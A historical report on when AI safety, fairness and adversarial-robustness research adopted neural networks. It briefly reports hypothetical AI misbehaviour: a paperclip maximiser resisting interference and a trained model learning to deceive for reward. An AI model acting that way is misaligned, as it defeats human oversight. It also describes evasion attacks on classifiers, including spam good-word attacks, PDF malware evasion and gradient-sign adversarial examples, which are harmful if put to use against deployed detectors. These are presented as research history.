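# Why AI Safety, Fairness and Adversarial-Robustness Research Took Up Deep Learning at Different Times

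## The three communities and the question of timing

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Several groups of researchers study how the resulting systems go wrong. Fairness researchers ask whether automated decisions treat people unjustly. Adversarial-robustness researchers ask whether an opponent can trick a model. AI safety researchers worry that highly capable AI will act against human interests. All three groups now study neural networks, the type of model behind chatbots and modern image recognition, but they did not all start at the same time. A common account holds that fairness and robustness researchers worked on neural networks from the start and that AI safety researchers came to them late. Assessing and explaining that account requires looking at dates as well as ideas.

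Fairness research deals with systems that make or inform decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. The concern is that these decisions can be systematically unjust even when the predictions are accurate. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) gives an example from the US Federal Trade Commission, which says that an employer must not disfavour a protected group even if data analysis shows that its members quit sooner. Computer scientists do much of this work, together with lawyers and social scientists, and their main conference is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Fairness is part of the wider field of AI ethics, which Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology in *Mind the Gap!* They say an ethics researcher tends to blame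 a failure on a social and technical system that encodes old inequities, whereas a safety researcher would blame a badly specified objective.

Research on adversarial robustness assumes an attacker who alters a model's input until the model errs, for example to get an advertisement past a spam filter or to make a camera misread a stop sign. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and people often cannot see the alteration. A model can do very well on ordinary tests and still fail this way, because those tests draw their inputs from the same source as the training data, while an attacker searches for inputs that the model gets wrong. The researchers come from machine learning and computer security, and they are a community in a looser sense than the other two groups. When Sam Bowman mapped AI safety and its neighbours for newcomers in 2022, he included an entry for the FAccT community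 but not for adversarial robustness, probably because adversarial robustness was a topic within machine learning rather than a separate subculture.

AI safety, in the narrow sense that matters for the timing question, is research motivated by the risk that highly capable AI acts against human interests. The systems in question mostly do not exist yet. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) retells the standard illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent machine whose only goal is making paperclips turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who interferes, since interference means fewer paperclips. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) warns that a system trained like today's best models could learn to deceive people because deception earns it a higher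 reward. The early figures on Bowman's map are Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), outside any university. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a community held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting, papers and prize competitions.

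The borders between the three communities are not obvious. Roytburg and Miller list robustness among the historic concerns of AI safety, and by that definition a good part of AI safety was always within machine learning. This report sorts work by motive so that the contrast between the communities stays testable. A paper on adversarial examples counts as AI safety only if its authors had dangerous future AI in mind, though some people will still belong to two communities.

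### Neural networks and the start of the clock

A classifier is a program that puts an input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam. A simple one turns the input into numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

If the score is positive, the model labels the message as spam. Training sets the weights and the constant b. The programmer collects examples with known answers and measures the model's error on them with a formula called a loss. The computer then repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The programmer judges the model by its error on examples not used in training.

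A neural network is made of layers of simple units. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a simple non-linear function (a common choice replaces negative numbers with zero). Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer gives one score per category. Without the non-linear step, each score would be just a weighted sum of the original inputs. Deep learning is machine learning with many such layers. In the older approach to image recognition, researchers designed features by hand, such as local patterns of light and dark, and a simpler model weighed them. A deep network starts from raw pixel values, and training produces both the features and their weights.

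For most of the field the change to deep learning has a date. ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million hand-labelled images. From 2010 there was a yearly contest on a subset of about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts. A program could offer five labels per picture, and it made an error if none of the five matched the correct one. The organisers' own history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), gives these winners:

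| Year | Winning team | Type of model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Hand-designed features, simpler classifier | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | Hand-designed features, simpler classifier | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (the network now known as AlexNet) | Deep neural network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Deep neural network | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Deep neural network | 6.7% |

The runner-up in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The older methods had therefore stopped improving, and all of that year's gain came from the one deep network in the contest. A year later, the vast majority of entries used deep networks.

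Deep networks had won competitions before autumn 2012. Dotan and Milli, who date the ImageNet contest to 30 September 2012, count four computer-vision competitions that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had won with deep networks in the previous sixteen months. Schmidhuber's own chronology, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), includes a 2011 traffic-sign contest in which a network did twice as well as humans. Although this evidence was already available, the rest of machine learning took notice only in autumn 2012, which makes it a reasonable starting point for comparing one community's delay in taking up deep learning with the field's.

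It also limits what "from the start" can mean. Dotan and Milli quote three pioneers of deep learning, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as saying that mainstream researchers had largely abandoned the networks used for images until that contest. So working in a machine-learning department before 2012 did not by itself make anyone familiar with neural networks, and a 2010 fairness paper about another kind of model does not show that fairness researchers were late to deep learning.

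### Location

One explanation is where the researchers worked. Fairness and adversarial-examples researchers belonged to the machine-learning field. They asked whether a classifier was unjust or could be tricked, and these questions applied to whatever classifier their colleagues were using. When their colleagues switched to deep learning, they began studying it too, without needing a theory about the future of AI. Dotan and Milli describe how a field comes to favor a type of model. Researchers who commit to the model choose problems with it in mind, companies release software that makes it easy to build, and workshops form around it, including at least seven on deep learning at a single 2019 conference. AI safety researchers at independent institutes had little exposure to these influences, since they had no colleagues nearby who trained neural networks and no reviewers who asked for results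 on them.

"Location" combines at least four things, though: employer, training, collaborators and place of publication. These often don't match. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a critical account of the field's institutions, mentions Jacob Hilton, who studied reinforcement learning (training by reward) at OpenAI and kept that background when he moved to the non-profit Alignment Research Center, which he now runs. Staff at AI companies can work on machine learning all day without their employer letting them publish. Publication is also a weak signal because machine-learning researchers of every kind now post papers online before peer review, or without it.

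The same article reports the reasons non-academic safety researchers gave David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, for staying away from machine-learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, which concerns collaborators, and that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, which concerns training. They also said that they were too busy and that nobody wanted to, which concerns neither. A finding that "location mattered" would not alone show which of these reasons explained their absence.

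### Outlook

The rival explanation is about belief. Early AI safety writers commonly pictured advanced AI as a utility maximiser, an idealised agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value of U, where U is a fixed numerical measure of how good each outcome is. The expected value is the average of U over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will…* disputes one argument for this picture, which starts from the claim that a useful AI will not be exploitable. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with, but less money. According to the argument, an agent that avoids every trap of this sort behaves as if it maximised some U.

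Somebody who held this picture could dismiss neural networks on two grounds. They might look irrelevant, because if the danger follows from the agent's goal and competence, its implementation hardly matters and an image classifier has little to teach. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, as Burden and colleagues note, deliberately leaves the implementation open. Or they might look unsuitable, because safety would depend on writing down the right utility function U and keeping it in place, and a network with 60 million learned weights (the size of the 2012 winner) has no line of code where U is written. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) argues, on the contrary, that hand-written goals are unworkable in a complex world, so any real agent will have to learn its utility function from examples. If that is right, the safety problem lies in the trained network.

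*Another argument against maximizer centric alignment*, an essay written after language models had become good programmers, argues that early thinking about AI risk came from a time when people could barely imagine general intelligence as anything but a maximiser. Its example is Bostrom's discussion of AI software engineers, in which the user has to supply a formal criterion for a correct program, whereas users now ask in plain English. This is one reader's impression of one book, and several replies object that the maximiser describes how a sufficiently capable system would behave, whatever is inside it, and was never a forecast of how engineers would build one. A commenter on *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers* suggests that researchers used the maximiser because nobody had good mathematics for weaker kinds of goal-directed system. If so, they used it more because it was the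 tool available than because they were committed to it, and they would have needed a better tool to give it up.

Burden and colleagues point out that modelling AI systems as rational agents followed a trend in AI research at large, so outsiders were not the only ones who saw AI this way.

A subtler version of the outlook explanation concerns vocabulary. According to *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, machine-learning and safety researchers worked with different basic concepts. Machine-learning researchers thought of goals as set by a reward function, so even "giving an AI an instruction in natural language" did not properly fit their framework. Safety researchers who wanted to work with them first had to translate their ideas into its terms. This difference is hard to attribute to belief alone, since people pick up concepts from those they talk to.

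The two explanations are also connected in other ways. People's beliefs affect where they work. Hilton remarks in Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend that time writing papers. Krueger says in the same article that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe", so AI safety researchers were outside academia partly because of what academics believed.

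### Dating uptake

When did a community take up neural networks? Three markers give three answers:

- The first experiment is the earliest work in which members of the community train or test a neural network in order to study their own kind of failure.
- The first research agenda is the earliest document that sets out a list of open problems about such models and invites others to work on them.
- Common practice begins when most of the community's new empirical work uses neural networks.

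A single early paper may be a side project that colleagues ignored, so it cannot show what a community did. In computer vision, for example, a deep network had won a contest by 2011 at the latest, but deep networks did not become common practice until 2013. A research agenda is also unreliable evidence, because people can announce one that hardly anyone carries out. Common practice is the best evidence of the three but the hardest to measure, especially for AI safety. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reports that, as of 2021, AI safety had regular workshops at the large AI conferences but no conference of its own, so there is no single conference programme in which to count papers.

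The communities' ages complicate the comparison. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formation of AI safety and AI ethics as organised fields largely to the mid-2010s, after the 2012 ImageNet result from which delay is measured. A group that formed then could have used neural networks from the start and still be years behind ImageNet. MIRI already existed in 2012, so late formation would not explain any delay there.

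### What each explanation predicts

| Where to look | If location decided the timing | If outlook decided it |
|---|---|---|
| People inside machine learning who feared dangerous future AI | They take up neural networks about when their colleagues do | They hold off for as long as they picture AI as a utility maximiser |
| People outside machine learning who expected advanced AI to be a neural network | Their experiments come late, for want of colleagues, code and hardware | They write agendas early and run experiments as soon as they find help |
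| One person or organisation over time | A new job or new co-authors come before the new subject | A change of mind comes before the new subject, even in the old job |
| Fairness and adversarial robustness | Both follow soon after 2012, with similar delays | The delays may differ, according to which models each group expected to do harm |

A typical AI safety researcher of 2012 worked outside machine learning and was familiar with utility maximisers. That description fits both columns equally well, so typical researchers can't help distinguish between them. Only the exceptions in the first two rows can, and there may not be many of them.

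The last row also needs care because, as Dotan and Milli observe, deep learning usually needs large datasets, and other models can often do better on small ones. A fairness researcher with data on a few thousand loan applicants might sensibly prefer a simpler model, regardless of where they work or what they believe about the future. A long delay in fairness research would therefore be evidence against the location explanation, but it wouldn't support the outlook explanation.

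## 2004 to 2018: adversarial attacks, from spam filters to neural networks

The first attacks on learned classifiers that researchers studied came from email spammers. Spam filters trained on examples worked well until spammers found that they could get messages through by adding ordinary words or breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) turned this contest into a research problem in *Adversarial Classification*. They pointed out that nearly every learning algorithm assumes that the source of its data does not react to the algorithm, whereas spammers rewrite their messages in response to the filter. All five were computer scientists at the University of Washington, and they presented the paper at KDD, a conference on data mining, a field closely related to machine learning.

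They studied naive Bayes, which they called the de facto standard for spam filtering. A naive Bayes filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and it treats the words of a message as independent pieces of evidence. In effect it computes a weighted sum. The weight of a word is roughly the logarithm of its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail, so words typical of spam have positive weights and words typical of ordinary mail have negative ones. Suppose that a filter blocks every message with a score above 3.0, and that training has produced these weights (invented for the example):

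| Word | Weight | In the original spam? | In the altered spam? |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | +2.0 | yes | yes |
| winner | +1.8 | yes | yes |
| click | +1.2 | yes | yes |
| meeting | −1.3 | no | yes |
| thanks | −0.9 | no | yes |
| **Score** | | **5.0** | **2.8** |

The filter blocks the original and delivers the altered message, even though both contain the same sales pitch. Because the filter is linear, "meeting" lowers the score by 1.3 whatever else the message contains. A spammer who finds a few words with large negative weights can therefore paste them into every message.

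In Dalvi and colleagues' version of the game, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses one point for each added word, so adding up to 20 words is worthwhile. They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages without an attack and all 481 when the spammer could add words. A filter that took the spammer's best strategy into account missed only 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved one missed 164.

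The improved filter depended on generous assumptions. Each side knew the other's costs, and the spammer planned the attack against an ordinary filter, unaware that this one was built to counter it. When the researchers ran the game for many rounds, it never settled. The good words that spammers relied on became signs of spam, spammers stopped using them, and they became good words again.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. Starting with one blocked message and one accepted message, the attacker changes the first into the second one word at a time. The word that flips the verdict must have a non-zero weight, and the message at that point lies close to the threshold, so the attacker can use it to test other words. Lowd and Meek proved that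 when features are yes-or-no, as with words, even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict may be computationally intractable. Yet an attacker can still beat the classifier without fully working out how it decides, using a manageable number of queries to find a disguise that changes at most twice the minimum number of words.

Lowd and Meek tested the idea in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, using filters trained on half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already doing it. But adding 150 or fewer words that are common in news articles or online discussions and rare in spam got half of the blocked spam through. When test messages guided the choice of words, 30 were enough. They also compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which is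 also a weighted sum but gets its weights from being trained to separate the two classes directly. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam. But an attacker would gain more from learning its single most negative feature, which supplied 63% of the shift needed to get a typical blocked message through, against 13% for naive Bayes.

According to *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), Barreno and colleagues published a well-known paper in 2006 that questioned whether machine learning in general was suitable at all for settings with an opponent. They sorted attacks by whether the attacker tampers with the training data (now called poisoning) or only with the inputs to a finished model (evasion), and they sketched possible defences. The spam attacks above are all evasion, and so are adversarial examples.

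Biggio and Roli wrote their history partly to correct a date. They complained that many papers on deep networks treated 2014 as the year the field began, because a famous paper on neural networks came out at a conference that year. They listed the work on spam from 2004 onwards, a 2007 NIPS workshop on the subject, and a yearly workshop on AI and security that ran for the tenth time in 2017. They had a stake in the correction, since their own group at the University of Cagliari had done a good deal of the earlier work, but the dates support them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, still wrote that research on adversarial attack and defence began in 2014, although they acknowledged early studies of other kinds of model.

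The earlier work did not cover neural networks. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that research on evasion had dealt with linear classifiers and a somewhat broader family of classifiers with simple decision boundaries, leaving out most of the interesting nonlinear ones. Two groups independently filled this gap in 2013, within three months of each other and for different reasons.

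### Two discoveries in 2013

Computer-security researchers studied evasion using PDF files, which attackers often use to carry malicious code. Early in 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDFs and tried to evade it. Their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. The detector was a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM), and they guessed that its nonlinearity protected it. A linear SVM separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest training examples. A nonlinear SVM scores a new input by its similarity to stored examples, so its boundary can curve, and no fixed list of good words works on every input.

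Biggio and Roli recall reading that result and wondering what would happen if somebody designed the attack for a nonlinear classifier. They needed the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each input feature increases. A linear classifier's gradient is just its list of weights, but a nonlinear classifier's gradient varies with the input, so the attacker has to recompute it after every small step. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, presented the attack in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* at a European machine-learning conference in Prague in September 2013.

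Let g(x) be the classifier's score for an input x, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. Starting from a malicious file x, the attacker looks for an altered version x′ that solves this problem:

minimise g(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

Here d measures how much the attacker has changed the file, and d_max is the largest change allowed. The algorithm takes a small step in the direction that lowers g fastest, moves x′ back to the limit if it has gone too far, and repeats until the score stops improving. It keeps going after the score drops below zero because a file that only just passes would fail again if the defender moved the threshold slightly. The attacker therefore uses all of the allowed change to make the file look as legitimate as possible.

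Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious PDFs and 500 harmless ones, and described each file by how often about 100 structural keywords occurred in it. Removing content from a PDF tends to break it, so the attacker could only add keywords. The researchers set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files. Five to ten added keywords were almost always enough to get past the linear SVM, and nonlinear SVMs required somewhat more. The third type of detector, a neural network with one hidden layer, at first seemed much more robust than the SVMs.

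This robustness was mostly illusory, because far from the boundary the network's score was almost flat. The gradient there was close to zero and gave the algorithm no direction to follow. The researchers added a second term to the objective, which rewarded x′ for resembling known legitimate files. This gave the algorithm a usable gradient, and far more of the malicious files got through. The attack also worked for an attacker who couldn't inspect the detector but could collect 100 similar files, record the detector's verdicts on them and train a substitute. Files designed to evade the substitute fooled the original detector only slightly less often than files designed against the detector itself.

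The paper also shows the attack altering a handwritten 3 until a classifier labels it a 7. Biggio and Roli later called the altered images the first adversarial examples of handwritten digits against nonlinear algorithms. According to the 2013 paper, however, the target was a linear SVM, so of the two experiments, only the PDF one counts as an attack on neural networks.

Researchers who built deep networks made the other discovery, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They worked at Google, Facebook, New York University and the University of Montreal, and one of them, Ilya Sutskever, had co-written the paper on AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. They wanted to know what the networks had learned and were not thinking about attackers. One of their methods was to look for the smallest change to an image that altered the network's answer. According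 to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues expected to see a changed background or a differently shaped object. Instead, the altered images, which they called adversarial examples, looked the same as the originals.

For an image x whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l, they looked for a change r:

minimise ‖r‖, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

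Here f(x) is the label the network assigns and ‖r‖ is the overall size of the change. Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so they minimised a combination instead:

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is low when the network confidently gives the label l. The constant c sets how much the size of the change counts. They searched for a value of c at which the network gave the altered image the wrong label.

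The attack succeeded on every image and network tested, including AlexNet and a network of about a billion weights trained on ten million images from YouTube. AlexNet labelled a series of quite different images as an ostrich after each was invisibly altered. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, allowed more exact measurements. A network with two hidden layers got 1.64% of ordinary test digits wrong, but changing the pixels by an average of about 0.06 left a network of this kind with no correct answers. Random noise of size 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hard for people to read, yet the network still got 51% right. The network was therefore fragile only in particular directions, which random noise almost never hits.

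Szegedy and colleagues tested whether each network had its own accidental flaws by training separate networks on two halves of the MNIST training images. They found that the networks shared many weaknesses, even though they had no training images in common. The effect was weak at first. Digits altered to fool a network trained on one half caused an error rate of 5.9% in a network trained on the other, compared with between 2% and 3% for random noise of the same size. When the researchers enlarged the alterations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while equally strong noise still caused under 3%.

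| | Biggio and colleagues, September 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues, December 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Computer security | Deep learning |
| Aim | To evade a malware detector | To find out what networks had learned |
| Models | SVMs, networks with one hidden layer | Deep networks, and simpler models for comparison |
| Fixed in advance | The largest permitted change | The wrong label |
| Minimised | The detector's score | The size of the change |

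Later work on images mostly followed Szegedy and colleagues in looking for the smallest possible change, which Biggio and Roli consider a mistake when the purpose is security. A malware author does not care whether the alteration is small, as long as the program still runs. The smallest change is the right thing to measure when studying how sensitive a network is, which was the question Szegedy and colleagues started from. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, also treats the two papers as independent observations of one phenomenon.

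### The linear explanation and a one-step attack

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that such small changes matter so much because deep networks are too linear. Researchers had first guessed that the cause was the networks' extreme nonlinearity. The paper's argument starts with a linear classifier, which has the same problem as the spam filter, with pixels in place of words.

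Take a score that is a weighted sum of n pixels, and let the attacker move each pixel by at most ε. The best plan is to raise every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lower every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. All the small contributions then push the same way, and the score rises by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

where m is the average absolute weight. An MNIST digit has n = 784 pixels. With m = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 0.1 × 0.02 × 784 ≈ 1.57. No single pixel contributes more than a trifle, but a score of 1.57 can easily separate one answer from another.

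Random noise shifts the score much less than a deliberate change of the same size. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift is about 0.1 × 0.02 × √784 ≈ 0.06. The attacker's shift is 28 times as large, and this ratio grows with the number of inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With the same weights and ε, a deliberate change would shift its score by about 301, while a random one would typically shift it by less than 1. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues had seen with their noisy digits.

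A deep network is not linear, but its designers deliberately build it from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. If the network is close to linear around a given image, then the gradient can stand in for the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss that the network was trained to reduce, θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient at each pixel, +1 or −1. The attack leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the image to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower it. The attack needs only one gradient calculation per image, which any deep-learning software can already do, while the 2013 method had to solve a new optimisation problem for each image.

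With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deep network of a type called maxout to 89.4%. The maxout network gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes are visible, since 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read the digits. Much smaller changes can work on photographs. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, they changed the answer of GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 ImageNet contest. Christian Szegedy was the first author of both the GoogLeNet paper and the 2013 paper on adversarial examples.

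The attack's success supports the linear explanation but does not prove it, since a method can work for reasons other than the ones that led to it. Other researchers have trained linear classifiers that do not show the vulnerability the theory predicts, and some doubt that the argument holds for large alterations. Zhang and colleagues describe the cause as an open question and list several competing explanations, such as gaps in the training data and reliance on fine visual detail that people do not notice. The method is still widely used despite the doubts about the theory.

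### Training on attacks, and defences that failed

Once attacks took little computation, researchers could defend a network through adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples during training, labelling them correctly and having the network learn from them. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the clean image and the loss on its altered version, and they kept generating new alterations as the network changed. The error rate on fast-gradient examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size still left error rates of 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise. Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits.

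Biggio and Roli point out that Dalvi and colleagues had already tried a similar idea in 2004, when they retrained a classifier on simulated attacks. The figure of 17.9% was also less reassuring than it looked, because it measured resistance to the same one-step attack that the network had been trained on. An attacker can instead take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each, as the Cagliari group had done with PDFs.

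A stricter approach treats training as a contest:

choose θ to minimise the average over training images of [ the largest value of J(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ within the permitted size ]

The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the worst permitted change to each image, and the trainer then adjusts the weights to counter it. For linear models, the worst change can be calculated exactly. It shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training against the attacker amounts to discouraging large weights. Biggio and Roli recount that researchers worked out this connection for linear SVMs before anyone applied it to deep networks, where no such exact formula exists.

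In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT made training against a worst-case attacker practical for deep networks. They approximated the worst change to an image by taking many gradient steps and moving back inside the permitted range after each one. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, their network classified about 89% of the images correctly under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the figure was only about 46%, even with a far tighter limit of 8 out of 255 intensity levels. A network of this kind classifies roughly 87% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so an attacker could reverse nearly half of its correct answers.

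Many other defences were much weaker than their inventors believed. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the output probabilities of another network, was popular early on. Attackers got around it by training a substitute model, designing examples to fool the substitute, and using them on the original. The Cagliari group had demonstrated this method with 100 files in 2013, and Biggio and Roli describe it as one of several results that deep-learning researchers independently rediscovered. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then broke several more defences by looking for confident errors instead of the smallest possible changes, an approach that also had a precedent in the PDF work.

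The best-known count of failed defences comes from 2018, when Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading deep-learning conference. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, which means they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the model's weaknesses. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. Madry's adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

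In 2013, the small neural network in the PDF experiment had also seemed robust because its gradient was close to zero, and Biggio and colleagues saw that this only stopped a naive attack. Much of the field had to learn this again five years later. Deep-learning researchers might have avoided some of the trouble by reading the security literature more closely, though that is hard to prove because the later defences hid their gradients in more complicated ways.

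By then some leading researchers doubted that the work had much to do with security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unconnected to any specific threat. Most of them worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, and one was Ian Goodfellow, who had helped establish the conventions they were criticising. An attacker who wants to get a forbidden image past a filter, for instance, can use any image that gets through, and need not make an invisible change to a particular permitted one. Limiting the size of the change made experiments easy to compare, and this seems to explain the limit's popularity better than any resemblance to real attacks.

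### What nine years without deep networks say about location

The people who attacked classifiers between 2004 and 2013 were well inside the machine-learning field. They worked in computer science departments and at Microsoft Research, held a workshop at NIPS and published in machine-learning conferences and journals. They did not start studying neural networks in 2004, so being in the field was not enough to make researchers study them. When Dalvi and colleagues listed the classifiers to which they hoped to extend their work, they named decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and SVMs.

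That counts against a crude version of the location explanation. But if researchers study whatever classifiers their colleagues use, which in spam filtering around 2004 meant naive Bayes, the explanation roughly predicts that work on deep learning would begin in 2013.

The first attack on neural networks came in September 2013, almost exactly a year after the ImageNet result, but it does not seem to have been influenced by it. The networks had a single hidden layer and took about 100 keyword counts as input, and the paper's references include none of the new work on deep image recognition. The Cagliari group turned to neural networks to test the claim that nonlinear classifiers were safe, and they would have had the same reason to do so without AlexNet. Belief in that claim, which concerned the security of methods rather than the future of AI, may also have caused some of the earlier delay.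 Biggio and Roli say the idea that nonlinear models are harder to evade was gaining popularity around 2010, and anyone who believed it had less reason to attack them.

Researchers who already worked on deep networks brought them into the subject. Sutskever had helped build AlexNet, and Szegedy went on to build GoogLeNet. They had trained networks and the computers to run them on, and they found adversarial examples while trying to understand their own models. Security researchers had started on the question nine years earlier but did not make that discovery. Whether people had trained deep networks, or worked alongside those who had, therefore predicts the order of events better than whether they published at machine-learning conferences.

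Security researchers might have ignored deep networks in 2012 because of their subject matter, even if they had shared an office with the people training them. Spam and malware detectors worked on counts of words and keywords, for which simple models did well, whereas deep networks had won their reputation on images and speech. We cannot tell from the 2013 papers whether subject matter or colleagues made the difference, because the researchers with deep-learning colleagues were also the ones working on images.

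### Dating the uptake

In September 2013, Biggio and colleagues presented the first adversarial experiment on neural networks of any depth, an attack on PDF detectors. Szegedy and colleagues released the first such experiment on deep networks in December 2013, about fifteen months after the ImageNet contest. The December date is better for measuring delay, since the rest of the field was taking up deep networks rather than the small, older kind.

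The first research agenda is harder to identify. Barreno and colleagues proposed something like one in 2006, but it concerned machine learning in general. The 2013 and 2014 papers raised questions about neural networks and left some of them to future work, but did not set out a programme for others to follow. Biggio and Roli came closer in 2017 with a review that covers deep networks and ends with the limitations of existing work and the challenges ahead. By then, many researchers were already working on the subject. This community seems to have taken up neural networks without an agenda, since the attacks were easy to reproduce and each new defence gave researchers a reason to try to break it.

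Research on adversarial attacks probably began to focus commonly on neural networks in 2016 or 2017. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers from the preceding two years on defending against adversarial examples, and NIPS held a public competition on adversarial attacks and defences in 2017. The date is an estimate because their count doesn't separate out the papers that used neural networks. The shift to deep networks is clear enough, though. Zhang and colleagues write that early studies targeted SVMs, decision trees and similar models, and that most research since has targeted deep networks.

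## 2008 to 2018: fairness research, from data mining to neural networks

Psychologists who designed exams worked out much of the mathematics of fairness decades before computer scientists needed it. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers and federally funded universities, and people soon asked whether hiring and admission tests broke the new law. Hutchinson and Mitchell recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2019) that researchers spent 1966 to 1976 trying to define unfairness in tests mathematically. T. Anne Cleary of Educational Testing Service called a test biased if a formula that predicts college grades from test scores consistently predicts too high or too low for one group. Robert Thorndike replied that fairness depends on how a college uses the scores. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection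 whatever their group. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick examined a version that also requires equal chances across groups for people who would fail.

These definitions conflict. Richard Darlington proved in 1971 that Cleary's and Thorndike's can both hold only in special cases, such as when a test predicts perfectly, and nobody could choose between them by calculation. Research on the question nearly stopped after 1976. Forty years later, computer scientists rediscovered Cole's definition and the one that Petersen and Novick had examined. A test score is usually a weighted sum of answers, much like a spam filter's score, but neither definition depends on that, and anyone who knows the decisions and the outcomes can check whether a test meets them.

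### Rules and naive Bayes

Fairness research in computer science began in data mining. Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini of the University of Pisa presented *Discrimination-aware Data Mining* in 2008 at KDD, the conference where Dalvi and colleagues had presented their spam game four years earlier. They studied if-then rules that a program extracts from records of past decisions. Suppose a bank has refused 20% of the applicants from a certain district but 50% of the black applicants from that district. The refusal rate is 2.5 times as high when "black" is added to the rule's conditions, and an auditor can flag every rule whose ratio exceeds a chosen limit.

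Deleting the column for race does not solve the problem, because other columns, such as the postcode, can reveal it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) cites the Pisa paper for this point. This limitation is why later researchers tried to change the data or the model instead of just hiding a column.

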